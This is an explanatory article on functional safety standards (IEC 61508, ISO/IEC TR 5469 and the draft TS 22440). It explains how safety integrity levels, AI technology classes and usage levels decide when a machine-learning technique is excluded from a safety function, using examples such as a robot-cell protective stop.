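# When an AI technique should be kept out of a safety function

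## What a safety function must do and how that is judged

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with equipment that must respond correctly to keep people from harm, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, railway signalling or the interlock on a machine guard. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and many industries have their own versions of it. Engineers who follow the standard must show, before anyone relies on a system, that it will very seldom fail dangerously. For some artificial intelligence (AI) techniques, nobody knows how to show this. Engineers may then decide on exclusion, which means that they neither use the technique in that role nor rely on it there in any safety argument.

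### From hazard to safety function

Take a robot cell, a fenced part of a factory floor where an industrial arm swings heavy parts at speed. Workers bring material in through the one opening in the fence. If a worker steps through while the arm is running, the arm must stop before it can reach them.

IEC 61508 has an exact term for each element of this scene. The main definitions appear in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in functional safety. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the moving arm. A hazardous event is one that may end in harm, here a worker coming within reach of the arm while it moves. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so an engineer can lower it by making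 collisions rarer or by slowing the arm so that a collision bruises a worker instead of crushing them.

In this vocabulary, safety means freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so some risk can remain. In an overview of the standard, IEC (2022) describes tolerable risk as the risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. TR 5469 uses the current state of the art instead of those values. The two criteria can lead to different judgements, because a better detector advances the state of the art as soon as it exists, even if the level of injury society accepts has not changed.

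A safety function is meant to bring equipment to a safe state, or keep it there, in respect of a specific hazardous event. For the cell, the safe state is an arm at standstill with its brakes on, and the safety function that puts it there when somebody enters is called a protective stop. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives two examples of safety functions, the protective stop and the emergency stop. Some machines, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot reach a safe state simply by stopping.

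Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on such functions working correctly. In a basic guide to the standard, IEC (2004) gives the example of an electric motor that might overheat. A sensor in the windings that cuts the power provides functional safety because it has to respond to the motor's temperature. Insulation that withstands the heat is not functional safety, although it protects against the same hazard.

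The distinction matters because IEC 61508 recognises an order of preference for reducing risk:

1. inherently safe design, such as an arm too light and slow to injure anyone;
2. guards and protective devices, such as the fence and the protective stop;
3. information for users, such as warning signs and instructions.

*AI at work* (Becker, Junginger and colleagues, 2021) explains that ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, has the same three levels. Safety functions belong to the second level. A designer should therefore ask whether a gentler arm would make the stop unnecessary before asking whether an AI technique may stop the arm.

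A safety function also includes more than the component that makes the decision. In its 2004 guide, the IEC counts everything from the sensor through the control logic to the final actuator, including any critical action by a human operator. In the cell, that means the scanner that monitors the opening, the controller, the switches that cut the motor current, and the brakes. An AI technique's role is the job it does in or around this chain, such as deciding when to stop the arm, diagnosing a worn brake, or helping engineers write the controller's program.

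Engineers specify what a safety function must do, based on a hazard analysis, and how certain its performance must be, based on a risk assessment. The guide's worked example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. The required certainty depends on how bad the injury would be and how often people lift the cover.

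### Random and systematic failures

After years of switching, a relay in the robot cell may weld shut, and the motor current then keeps flowing when it should stop. This is a random hardware failure. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but engineers can estimate a failure rate from records of many relays. A second relay in series will usually still open when the first sticks.

Now suppose that the controller's program ignores the scanner for half a second after every tool change, because of an oversight that no reviewer caught. If a worker enters during that half-second, the arm keeps moving. This is a systematic failure, which means that it has a definite cause in the design or development, it recurs whenever the same conditions recur, and only a change to the design, manufacturing or procedures will remove it. Duplicating the controller does not help, because a second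 one with the same program would ignore the scanner at the same moment.

Egawa and Mariani distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. A fault is an abnormal condition that may reduce a unit's ability to do its job. An error is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the true or correct one. A failure occurs when the unit stops performing the required function or operates in a way other than required. In the cell, the oversight in the program is the fault, the conclusion that nobody is there is the error, and the arm's continued motion is the failure.

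In the 1970s designers worried mostly about random hardware failures. Software shifted their attention to systematic failures, the only kind programs have, since they do not wear out. Britain's Health and Safety Executive studied 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery, and the IEC overview of 2022 reproduces the results. Specification was the primary cause in 44% of cases, changes after commissioning in 20%, design and implementation in 15%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and installation and commissioning in 6%. About two-thirds of the failures were thus present before the systems entered service. The sample is small and probably not random, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But specification was the most common cause by a wide margin, and machine learning systems tend to be built without a specification.

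### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 expresses the required certainty as one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band for how often the function may fail dangerously. The standard uses two scales for these bands because some functions lie idle for years and others work all day. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, puts the dividing line between them at one demand a year.

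| Level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand (at most one demand a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent or continuous demand) | Risk reduction factor (per-demand scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | ≥ 10⁻² to < 10⁻¹ | ≥ 10⁻⁶ to < 10⁻⁵ | > 10 to ≤ 100 |
| SIL 2 | ≥ 10⁻³ to < 10⁻² | ≥ 10⁻⁷ to < 10⁻⁶ | > 100 to ≤ 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | ≥ 10⁻⁴ to < 10⁻³ | ≥ 10⁻⁸ to < 10⁻⁷ | > 1,000 to ≤ 10,000 |
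| SIL 4 | ≥ 10⁻⁵ to < 10⁻⁴ | ≥ 10⁻⁹ to < 10⁻⁸ | > 10,000 to ≤ 100,000 |

The last column is the reciprocal of the first scale. If a dangerous situation arises with frequency $f$ and the function fails on demand with average probability $p$, harm gets through with frequency

$$f_{\text{harm}} = f \times p,$$

so the function divides the risk by $1/p$. The IEC overview has the case of a hazard that would kill one person about every 10 years. A function with a risk reduction factor of 80, which lies in the SIL 1 band, stretches that to about 800 years. The death would be just as bad; only its frequency falls. Where several measures share the work, a safety argument has to state how much of the necessary reduction each component supplies, and that share is the component's claimed risk reduction.

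Workers enter a robot cell many times a day, so the hourly scale applies to it. Its numbers are easier to grasp in years. A function at the demanding end of SIL 2 fails dangerously once in ten million hours, or about 1,140 years of continuous running. The strictest figure in the table, 10⁻⁹ per hour, is also the lowest target that the standard lets anyone set for a single safety-related system. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a committee draft of the third edition, gives the reason: the limit represents what relatively complex systems can achieve at present. (The second edition, of 2010, is still the published one. The final vote on the third closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of publication.)

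A SIL applies to a whole safety function, not to one part of it. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* explains that engineers add up the hourly failure rates along the chain, and the sum has to stay under the limit for the level. A detector in the robot cell can therefore account for only part of that limit, because the controller and the brakes add to the same sum. The IEC guide of 2004 explains that when several functions share one system, the requirements of the strictest function apply to the entire system unless the functions are sufficiently independent of one another.

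A low failure rate is not enough by itself to achieve a SIL. ABB, which supplies safety systems, lists two further conditions. The first concerns how many faults the hardware architecture can tolerate and what share of its failures are safe. The second is systematic capability, which grades the confidence that design and development have kept out systematic failures.

### Why observed performance is not enough

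That last condition exists because a design flaw does not have a failure rate in the way that a relay does. How often the flaw does damage depends on how often its triggering conditions occur, and designers who do not know of the flaw cannot know that either. The IEC draft of 2025 states that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, but it permits engineers to claim that a function meets its numerical target, provided they have met all the standard's requirements.

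Nobody has measured the number that results. According to the draft, it rests on experience and judgement from industrial practice: people who specified, reviewed and tested software in certain ways ended up with systems that seldom failed dangerously. The claim can be no better than that experience, which comes from software that people specified and wrote. TR 5469 describes a robust body of knowledge about avoiding systematic failures in systems without AI, and adds that functions containing machine learning are typically developed differently. A developer therefore cannot simply assume that the same experience supports a claim about those functions.

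Testing remains essential, but a programmable system can behave in too many ways to test them all, and observing the failure rates in the table directly would take centuries. Engineers therefore reason from the cases they have tested to the cases they have not, which requires knowing something about how the system works. If they know that a stopping program compares each distance reading with a fixed boundary, they can infer a great deal about every other position from a few tests on either side of the boundary. Without that knowledge, they can infer little from the same tests about positions they have not tested.

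A required property is something that must be true of a technique before anyone can rely on it in a role, and several of the properties that IEC 61508 asks of software serve to license this kind of reasoning. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, list those that Part 3 of the standard, on software, associates with software design. The glosses apply them to the stopping program:

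- correctness against the software safety requirements specification: for each requirement, a reviewer can find the code that carries it out;
- freedom from intrinsic design faults, such as a division by zero or two processes that wait for each other for ever, which are wrong whatever the specification;
- simplicity and understandability, so that an engineer who did not write the program can follow why the arm stops;
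- predictability of behaviour: given a set of readings, that engineer can work out in advance what the controller will do;
- a design that people can verify and test.

In the 2025 draft of Part 3, IEC (2025) keeps an annex on properties of this kind and ties them to systematic capability.

### How a learned model departs from this

A plain scanner stops the arm for a drifting sheet of cardboard as well as for a worker. A factory might reasonably prefer a camera and a machine-learning model that tells people from objects. Becker and colleagues observe that data-driven models can outperform classical software at recognising objects, and that AI-based collision avoidance could let automated vehicles work more flexibly and in more places.

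The developers of such a model collect images, label them, choose a loss function (a formula that scores how wrong the model's answers are), and let an optimisation procedure adjust the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until the score is good. They do not write down what a person looks like. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469, the selection of training data and the loss function together take the place of a formal specification. The developers' requirements are implicit in the images, so a reviewer has no separate statements to trace to separate parts of the model.

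At the top level, the specification is to stop the arm when a person enters. It is harder to specify what counts as detecting a person. TR 5469 gives the example of detecting every pedestrian on a road, where it is unclear how anyone could define all the cases, including a person in a wheelchair. It also offers a partial answer. Existing standards for protective sensors, such as IEC 61496, break person detection down into functions that engineers can trace, whatever the underlying software. For example, a certain number of pixels or measurement samples must return a value within a stated tolerance. Such specifications will define much of what a sensor must deliver, but they do not establish whether a worker who crouches behind a trolley in a reflective coat will register as a person.

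The other properties are weakened too, though not all in the same part of the system. Engineers can review the software libraries that run the model like any other code. They cannot see a flaw in the learned numbers this way, because a batch of wrongly labelled images leaves no faulty line to find. Developers also cannot easily repair one behaviour without affecting others. If they add images of crouching workers to the training data, they may also change how the model responds to workers who stand. In conventional safety software, each measure against a risk is usually separate enough for engineers to check by itself.

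A trained model whose parameters no longer change always computes the same answer from the same image, although people often describe these models as random. However, people have no way to predict its answer for an image they have not yet tried. Testing is also harder than for a hand-written program, where the branches of the code correspond roughly to the cases the programmer had in mind, so tests that exercise every branch also exercise those cases. In a typical neural network, every image passes through much the same arithmetic, so a handful of images can run all the code and leave most kinds of worker untested.

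A learned model can be wrong even when nothing in it is broken. The camera works and the code runs as written, but the model can still classify a cell as empty when a worker is inside. This is a systematic failure, because the same image will produce the same mistake again. A good average does not rule it out, since a model that misses one worker in ten thousand may miss the same worker whenever he wears a particular coat. TR 5469 accepts that better accuracy suggests better quality but does not regard it as generally enough to ensure the properties that functional safety needs.

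AI techniques differ greatly in how far they depart from the standard's expectations. Where scientists already understand how the inputs determine the output, a model can be transparent and reasonably complete, and engineers can demonstrate that it meets functional safety requirements. An example would be a model that estimates a motor's temperature from its current and the laws of heat flow. Detecting people with a camera is different because there is no comparable theory of what people look like in images.

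## Sorting techniques by class and by role

Clause 6 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, grades each AI technique twice. The technology class records how far the technique can meet the required properties, and the usage level records how directly it affects a safety function. A table combines the two grades. This allows finer distinctions than a rule keeping all AI out of safety functions, which would treat the motor-temperature model and the person detector alike. TR 5469 presents the scheme as an example, so a company can classify its techniques differently without contradicting it.

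Engineers choose the required properties for each application before either grade is set, using standards such as IEC 61508 and the risk factors reviewed in clause 8. For a warehouse robot that uses a neural network in its protective stop, the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of the report lists six properties. Engineers must be able to specify what the network should do, verify that it does so, interpret its results and account for its design. They must also know how it performs with disturbed inputs (robustness) and in surroundings that differ from its training images (domain shift).

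### Three technology classes

A technique is Class I if engineers can develop and review it with existing functional safety standards. It is Class II if those standards do not fully cover it but engineers can identify additional requirements, methods and techniques that achieve the necessary risk reduction. It is Class III if the standards do not cover it and no such additions satisfy the required properties.

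A technique's class depends on what people know how to demonstrate about it, not on how well it performs. A detector that has never missed a worker could still be Class III if nobody can show that it will go on finding them. A crude detector with three hand-set thresholds could be Class I and still fail its review, because Class I means only that the established methods apply, and those methods may well show that the detector is useless.

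A technique is in Class II if the team can name the work that would settle the open questions about it, even if that work is expensive. The team might need, for example, 200,000 more labelled images, a second group of testers and another year. A technique is in Class III if nobody can name that work, whatever the budget.

A technique's class depends largely on where the model's parameters come from. When engineers set them by hand, as they often can for a linear function or a set of logical rules, the parameters reflect knowledge that other engineers can review, and TR 5469 treats the technique as Class I. A technique with learned parameters can also be Class I if engineers analyse and verify the parameters afterwards. For example, if a model learns from data how fast a motor loses heat, an engineer can compare that one figure with the physics of the casing. Nobody can check the millions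 of parameters in an image network this way. If people could completely explain such a network's behaviour, it could also count as Class I, though TR 5469 mentions this only as a theoretical possibility.

The boundary between Classes II and III is less firm than the definitions suggest. Annex B of TR 5469 classifies its two worked examples, a car's camera network and the warehouse robot's network, as Class II because methods are available to satisfy the properties. For the car, the annex works through only one property, specifiability, at one stage of development. The entries include images from different road types and weather conditions, two independent annotators for every image, and a third for a randomly chosen 10%. For the robot, it works through verifiability, with criteria such as test plans and independently reviewed results.

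The definition of Class II requires methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction, but neither example gives a target failure rate or a calculation showing that the listed methods would reach one. A team can have a method for every property and still fall short of the necessary reduction, so someone who copied the annex could easily put a technique in Class II that belongs in Class III. There is no worked example of Class III to compare it with, only a remark that deep learning models are likely to be Class II or Class III.

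KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, raised a different objection while the report was still a draft. According to its *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, the class rests solely on compliance with existing or future functional safety standards, and opinions on that criterion differ. A technique can therefore change class when a committee publishes a standard, even if the technique itself stays the same. This is a problem mainly for the boundary between Classes I and II, which depends on what the standards cover. The boundary between Classes II and III depends on whether suitable methods exist at all, in a standard or elsewhere.

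### Six usage levels

The second grade concerns the technique's role. The right-hand column below applies each level to the robot cell.

| Usage level | Position of the AI technique | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions for the system function | A network that decides from camera images when to stop the arm |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, but unable to make those decisions | A network that diagnoses wear in the brakes |
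| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that writes the stopping program |
| B2 | Only in development, for a function that cannot | A tool that helps to write a warning display, which leaves the decision to an operator |
| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | A model that plans the arm's path |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and behaviour control | A model that counts finished parts on a separate computer |

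The letters roughly follow the three uses of AI that Egawa and Mariani list in their summary of the report's scope. Level A covers AI inside a safety function, and Level B covers AI that helps people design one. Levels C and D cover AI that runs equipment while a conventional safety function protects people from that equipment.

A usage level does not measure how much harm a failure could do. A network that stops a conveyor before it pinches a finger and a network that stops a train are both A1. KAN also criticised the draft because its levels do not reflect the actual risk from the system as a whole. The published version partly addresses this by referring to the necessary risk reduction in its definition of Class II. The risk assessment determines that reduction, so the same network could be Class II where the function needs SIL 1 and Class III where it needs SIL 3. But the table has no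 column for SILs, so engineers have to supply them themselves.

### Crossing the two grades

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | Risk reduction concepts of existing standards | An appropriate set of requirements for each level | No suitable set of properties and methods known at publication | No |
| D | Risk reduction concepts of existing standards | Same as Class I | Same as Class I | Possible |

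In the original table, levels A1 to C each have their own row. The Class II cells in these rows have identical wording, but the requirements differ because engineers derive them for each level from existing risk reduction concepts and the measures in clauses 8 to 11. For Class III, a single entry covers all five levels. A Class III technique therefore cannot be used in a safety function, a supporting diagnostic or a development tool, or even in an indirect role at Level C. At Level D the class does not matter, because the safety argument depends only on the technique not interfering with the safety function. Engineers can establish this by examining the barrier around the technique.

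TR 5469 states in its Class III entry that no appropriate set of properties with related methods "is known" at the time of publication, January 2024. This does not prove that no such methods can exist. The definition of Class III is stronger, stating that it is "not possible" to satisfy the properties, but the text that explains the classes again limits the claim to what was known at publication. The more limited reading is safer, but engineers who rely on the entry today have to check whether anyone has found a suitable method since.

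The entry is also a description rather than a ban, because a technical report sets no requirements. But Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, cautions that courts and other outside organisations treat such documents as guidance on how the profession sees the state of its practice, whether or not they are formally binding. A manufacturer who used a Class III technique to control a protective stop would break no rule in TR 5469, but might have to explain to a judge why it departed from the table.

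The last column comes from two footnotes. At levels A1 to C, a technique may learn only during development, after which its parameters stay fixed. At Level D, it may go on learning in use. The footnotes attach to the levels, so they also apply to Class I techniques. Learning in use is restricted because test results apply only to the system that was tested. If a person detector adjusts itself every night, its behaviour gradually moves away from what the engineers checked, and their evidence loses its value. Developers may still retrain a model in the laboratory, test it again and install the new version, as they would with any other software change.

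The rest of TR 5469 is less strict. Clause 8.2 recommends only considering self-changing systems "very carefully" before using them at levels A to C. The footnotes are more specific, and they match the introduction's concern that continuous learning undermines verification, although a developer who wanted a learning system in a safety function could still quote clause 8.2.

### A class for each element

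Egawa and Mariani arrange the layers of a component that contains AI in a hierarchy. The machine learning framework is at the top, followed by the model and the compiler that prepares it for use, the calculation libraries, the executable machine code and the hardware. Each layer can have its own class. The C++ libraries that multiply a network's numbers are ordinary software, which engineers can review under IEC 61508, so they may be Class I. The trained model that supplies those numbers is more likely to be Class II or III.

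Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the tables of techniques in the software part of IEC 61508 and notes how far each one applies to AI. Coding standards and structured programming suit the libraries but are "very difficult" to apply to the models. Formal proof works for parts of the code but hardly for a whole AI application. Other techniques, such as version control and black-box testing, apply to every layer.

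The division saves a great deal of work. In the warehouse robot, cameras feed a network that estimates distances, ordinary software turns the estimates into a three-dimensional view, and a further check decides whether something is too close. Only the network and the distance image it produces need the special treatment for AI, because existing standards cover the rest.

The division can also mislead a buyer. Annex A lists TensorRT, a program that converts trained models into a form that runs efficiently, as a certified tool. Such a certificate covers the execution of the model's arithmetic and is no evidence that the model will detect a worker behind a trolley. TR 5469 has no explicit rule for combining the classes of several elements, but one can be inferred. The stop depends on every layer, so a Class III model keeps the whole chain out of the role, however good the libraries are.

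Ladkin argues that some systems do not divide into a part specific to the application and a part generic enough for existing standards. In one wording of the report that Ladkin discusses, a model holds the knowledge and an algorithm merely consults it, much like a software library. The Indian edition makes the same division but calls the two parts "parameters" and "model". Ladkin's example of a system that does not divide this way is adaptive control, as in NASA's experiments with a modified F-15 fighter. A neural network in the controller helped the pilot keep flying with normal inputs after some control surfaces had stopped working. In the F-15, the generic part would have to be the controller itself, which contains the network and sends commands to the aircraft's actuators.

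The objection is sound, but it weakens the division into elements more than it weakens the table. When a system learns in operation, the rule that updates its parameters helps determine what it does next, so engineers cannot treat that rule as just a library. They can still use the table to judge such a controller in a safety function, because of the footnote on learning. Classifying the elements separately adds little to that judgment.

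### The exclusion argument

TR 5469 contains the materials for an argument against using Class III techniques, but nowhere sets it out. In numbered premises it runs as follows:

1. The role requires the technique to have certain properties.
2. No known method can show that the technique has all of them.
3. No known mitigation, inside the technique or in the system around it, closes the gap that remains.
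4. Engineers may not rely on a component for a given risk reduction unless they can show that it delivers that much.
5. Therefore engineers exclude the technique from that role, and claim no risk reduction for it there.

The first premise is often the easiest to change. TR 5469 mentions a design change that separates the risks from the influence of the AI model, which effectively moves the model to Level C. In the robot cell, engineers could leave the protective stop to the plain scanner and use the same camera network only to slow the arm early when somebody approaches, a role that requires much less of the network.

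The second and third premises are claims about the state of knowledge. Calling a technique "Class III" asserts both, but it is useful to keep them separate because one can be true without the other. For example, nobody may be able to predict what path a planning model will choose, so the second premise holds, while a simple speed limiter makes every path harmless, so the third is false. The methods that could move a technique into Class II include tests of the model (clause 9), architectures that contain its failures (clause 10) and development processes (clause 11). A single working method is enough to refute either premise. To support them, a team has to list the methods it considered and explain why each is inadequate for this role. Simply stating that it found no such method is weak evidence, especially after a short search.

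The fourth premise is a rule of conduct from general functional safety practice. Without it, the first three don't lead to a decision. The argument does not conclude that the technique is dangerous, so it avoids the fallacy of calling something false because nobody has proved it true. Engineers would treat a relay the same way if it had no failure records and they had no means of obtaining any. Even if it were the best relay ever made, they would have no figure to put into the calculation. The premise is harder to defend where the alternative to an unproven technique is no protection at all.

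Like its premises, the conclusion applies only to one technique in one role, with one required risk reduction, at one date. Excluding the technique means giving it a risk reduction factor of 1, so the other measures must supply all of the necessary reduction.

### Cases that strain the scheme

*A diagnostic network.* The network that monitors brake wear is at Level A2, because it sits in the safety-related system but does not decide when to stop the arm. A note in TR 5469 adds that the evaluation can change with the role of the diagnostic, which may be critical to safety or one minor contributor among many. The difference can be large. Suppose that the brake fails dangerously at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, too often for SIL 2. If the network catches 90% of these failures early enough for the cell to shut down safely, the rate of failures that nobody catches is

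$$(1 - 0.9) \times 2 \times 10^{-6} = 2 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per hour},$$

which is within the SIL 2 band. The network then supplies a factor of ten, and the function fails its target without it. If technicians measure the brake linings before every shift, and that inspection carries the safety argument, the same network may supply nothing that anyone relies on. Both arrangements are A2. The claimed risk reduction distinguishes them, and engineers should write it down next to the level. If the network is Class III, the first arrangement is out of the question. In the second, only the table stands in the way, because the fourth premise has nothing to apply to.

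An AI tool that generates the stopping program is at Level B1, since the finished program will stop the arm without human approval. On a strict reading of the table, a Class III tool may not write any of that program. But the tool produces ordinary source code, which engineers can read, trace to the specification and test. If they do all of that to the full extent of IEC 61508, their evidence concerns the code, and they need to rely on hardly any properties of the tool. TR 5469 accepts a similar route for trained models, in which people extract knowledge from a model and reimplement it as traditional software.

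So the strict reading goes further than the exclusion argument supports, as long as nobody relies on the tool. A team can easily start relying on it without noticing. It may shorten its reviews because the tool's code is usually good, or let the same tool write the tests. If the tool writes both the program and the tests, the same misunderstanding of the specification could enter both, and every test would pass. This is a realistic risk, since specification was the most common primary cause in the British study of 34 incidents. The safety argument would then depend on the tool, and the tool's class would matter.

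TR 5469 gives a model that changes how often a safety system must act as its example of Level C. For instance, a chemical reactor might have an emergency shutdown that fails in 0.5% of demands, within the SIL 2 band. If the temperature reaches the shutdown limit once in ten years under a conventional controller, harm occurs about once in 2,000 years. If an AI model then takes over the controls, runs the reactor hotter for a better yield, and reaches the limit once a year, harm occurs about once in 200 years. The risk is ten times as high, even though the shutdown is unchanged and still SIL 2.

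A model that keeps the reactor steadier raises the opposite problem. If it cuts demands on the shutdown from one a year to one in ten years, the designers may be tempted to install a cheaper shutdown. The safety argument would then depend on the model for a factor of ten. A note in TR 5469 places a technique at Level C if it clearly lowers the risk further and the risk would stay acceptable if the technique failed. The model meets that second condition only if the shutdown would be good enough without it.

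What matters at Level C is an upper limit on the demand rate, and nobody can establish one for a Class III model from the model itself. Engineers can sometimes do without this limit by designing the shutdown for the highest demand rate the plant could physically produce. The exclusion argument then no longer applies, although the table still has no route for the model at Level C. Reclassifying the model as Level D would stretch the definition of that level, because the model still affects how often the shutdown acts.

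A recent design for hydrogen-fuelled ships shows that the choice between Levels C and D is a practical one. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, describe an AI system for leaks that occur while a ship takes on compressed hydrogen. A group of small neural networks estimates the leak rate from early sensor readings. A Gaussian process, a statistical model, then forecasts how the gas will spread, with a margin of uncertainty, and operators see the result on a map. An independent shutdown with a conventional logic controller closes the valves when the gas reaches the concentration at which it can burn. Flehmig and colleagues assign the AI system to Level D because it is separate from this shutdown. Its leak-rate estimates were off by 0.052 grams per second on average on their test data, but that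 accuracy does not affect the usage level.

However, the forecast is meant to let operators act early and avoid the shutdown. If it works, the shutdown will have to act less often, which is the report's example of Level C. If it wrongly reassures the operators, the shutdown will have to act more often. The label matters because Level D permits any class of technique and, as Flehmig and colleagues note, models that update themselves in use. Their design is defensible if the shutdown is adequate for every leak that could occur without the forecast. Under the wording of TR 5469, though, Level C fits the design better.

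A hypervisor is a program that divides one computer into compartments, so that software in one cannot disturb software in another. TR 5469 lists hypervisors as a way to reach Level D. Suppose a Class III model plans the arm's movements in one compartment while the stopping program runs in another. The model cannot overwrite the stopping program's memory or use up its processor time, and engineers can verify this by examining the hypervisor, without knowing anything about the model.

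But the two programs share an arm. With the brakes slowing the arm at $a$ metres per second squared from a speed of $v$, the braking distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At $a = 5$, an arm moving at 1 metre per second needs 0.1 metres to stop, and at 2 metres per second it needs 0.4 metres. If the model doubles the speed, a protective stop that works perfectly may still act too late. This is presumably why the definition of Level D requires behaviour control as well as segregation. Here, a conventional limiter on the arm's speed would provide that control. Even then, the planned path affects how often the stop has to act, so the model may still belong at Level C. Models that control nothing, like the one that counts parts, are the easiest to place at Level D.

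### Statistical evidence for Class III

One sentence in TR 5469 is hard to reconcile with the report's table. Clause 10.2.5 covers statistical evaluation, in which engineers treat a trained model as a mathematical object with probabilistic behaviour and measure how often it errs. The clause ends with the remark that such information "is considered in the justification for Class II and Class III AI technologies". If no suitable methods are known for Class III, it is unclear how its use could be justified. Clause 9, on verification and validation, is more consistent with the table because it covers only Class II at levels A1 to C.

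According to TR 5469, statistical evaluation cannot establish a hard upper limit on the error rate. It can establish a confidence interval for the maximum error, provided the test data are sufficiently similar to the data the system will receive in use. TR 5469 also suggests including more examples of rare but serious events than would occur naturally, so that the tests reflect risk.

How much testing this takes depends on the target. If a function fails with probability $p$ on each demand, the chance that it passes $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To conclude with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 0.1, the upper limit for SIL 1, engineers need 29 faultless trials. For SIL 3, where the limit is 0.001, they need about 3,000. These numbers are modest, at least for functions with no more than one demand a year. But the trials must also be a fair sample of the situations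 in which the function will have to work, and for a camera that looks for people, nobody has a list of those situations to sample from. This is why techniques that perform well can remain in Class III even at SIL 1. IEC 61508 also requires systematic capability, which a count of successes does not establish.

The sentence can be reconciled with the table in two ways. Statistics may be one part of a justification that remains incomplete, in which case the mention of Class III is consistent with the table but of little practical use. Or statistics may help move a technique from Class III to Class II. If the operating conditions are narrow and well recorded, a fair sample becomes possible, and statistical testing can then serve as one of the additional methods that define Class II. The second reading makes better sense of the word "justification" and agrees with the dated wording of the Class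 III entry, but the text does not settle which is meant. Under either reading, clause 10.2.5 does not permit the use of a technique that is still in Class III.

### The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440

ISO and IEC are replacing TR 5469, a descriptive report, with a technical specification, which can contain requirements but ranks below a full international standard. According to the original proposal, which the British standards body BSI published for comment, general functional safety standards do not comprehensively address AI, and this makes it hard for industries to adopt the technology. The proposal builds on TR 5469 and cites the report's example classification as part of the groundwork.

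The project began as a single document, but in May 2024 the committees registered it as three: requirements (Part 1), guidance (Part 2) and examples of application (Part 3). According to the German standards institute DIN, Part 1 contains requirements for the same three uses of AI that TR 5469 covers, to be read together with the applicable functional safety standards. The specification will therefore supplement IEC 61508 and related standards. BSI says the specification will apply to all types of AI unless otherwise stated, with particular detail on machine learning.

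Part 3 has reached the committee draft stage, in which national bodies vote and comment on the text before the committee revises it. Serbia's standards institute says the vote closed on 11 April 2026. That does not mean the draft was approved, and Flehmig and colleagues describe the specification as still under development.

Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at Pepperl+Fuchs, gave some idea of the work's direction in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, written the week the group met in Sydney. He was uneasy about developers who "put some data into a system and cheer if it showed nice behaviour". He said the group was moving towards asking them for managed requirements, controlled versions and solid proof that the concept is valid. A technique for which nobody can supply such proof would fare no better under that approach than it does in the 2024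 table.

The other source is a webinar announcement from June 2026, Reynolds & Moore's *ISO/IEC TS 22440*, whose speaker, Jordan Punch, is a voting member of the working group. It lists four related concepts in the draft, abbreviated SWTC, AUL, AISC and AIP, so the scheme's vocabulary has apparently changed since TR 5469. It says the specification is expected to support applications including robot decision-making, object identification and machine learning models for safety monitoring, but that the content may still change. Neither this announcement nor the published scope statements mention Class III, so it is unclear whether the specification will keep the class, rename it or turn the 2024 finding into a prohibition.

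## When a required property cannot be shown to hold

The exclusion argument depends on the premise that no known method can show that a technique has the properties its role requires. People tend to shorten this to "you can't assure a neural network", which can mean at least four things. Each needs different evidence and stays true for a different length of time.

### Four meanings of "cannot"

Suppose the required property is that the network in the robot cell detects anybody who steps through the opening. An engineer who objects to the network may mean any of the following:

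- It lacks the property. Testers have a photograph of a worker in a grey coat, and the network classifies it as an empty cell.
- It must lack the property. When a stack of pallets hides a worker completely, the camera produces the same image as when nobody is there, and no program can give two different answers to one image.
- Nobody can yet show that it has the property. The network has found every worker in every test, but nobody knows how to infer from those tests that it will find the others.
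- Showing it would cost too much. A plan exists, but it needs two years and more money than the project has.

| Claim | What establishes it | Does it support exclusion? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technique lacks the property | A counterexample, or a measured failure rate above the target | Yes, for this version | Until developers change the technique and test it again |
| It must lack the property | A proof from stated assumptions | Yes, for every version | As long as the assumptions hold |
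| Nobody can yet show the property | A search through the known methods, with a reason why each one fails | Yes, because engineers may not claim what they cannot show | Until somebody finds a method |
| Showing it would cost too much | An estimate | Only as one organisation's choice | Until the price or the budget changes |

One counterexample refutes a claim about every worker, but not a claim that a function fails at most once in a thousand demands. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) roughly compares the error rates of data-driven models with the failure rate SIL 4 allows. Models for common classification tasks typically got between one input in ten and one in a thousand wrong, whereas SIL 4 allows fewer than one failure in ten thousand demands. The comparison is loose, since a camera takes many images of a worker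 who walks in, and a miss in one image need not mean a missed worker. The figures are also four years old. But if a model really performs at that level, its problem is poor performance, which more evidence would only confirm.

Proofs of impossibility are permanent but usually narrow. The argument about the pallets rules out every program that receives only that image, including programs not yet written, but it leaves open the option of adding a second camera on the other side of the pallets.

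A technique belongs in Class III when nobody yet knows how to show that it has the required property. If a method is known but too expensive, the technique stays in Class II. The line between the two classes blurs when a known method could never be carried out in practice, such as a test that would take 3,000 years.

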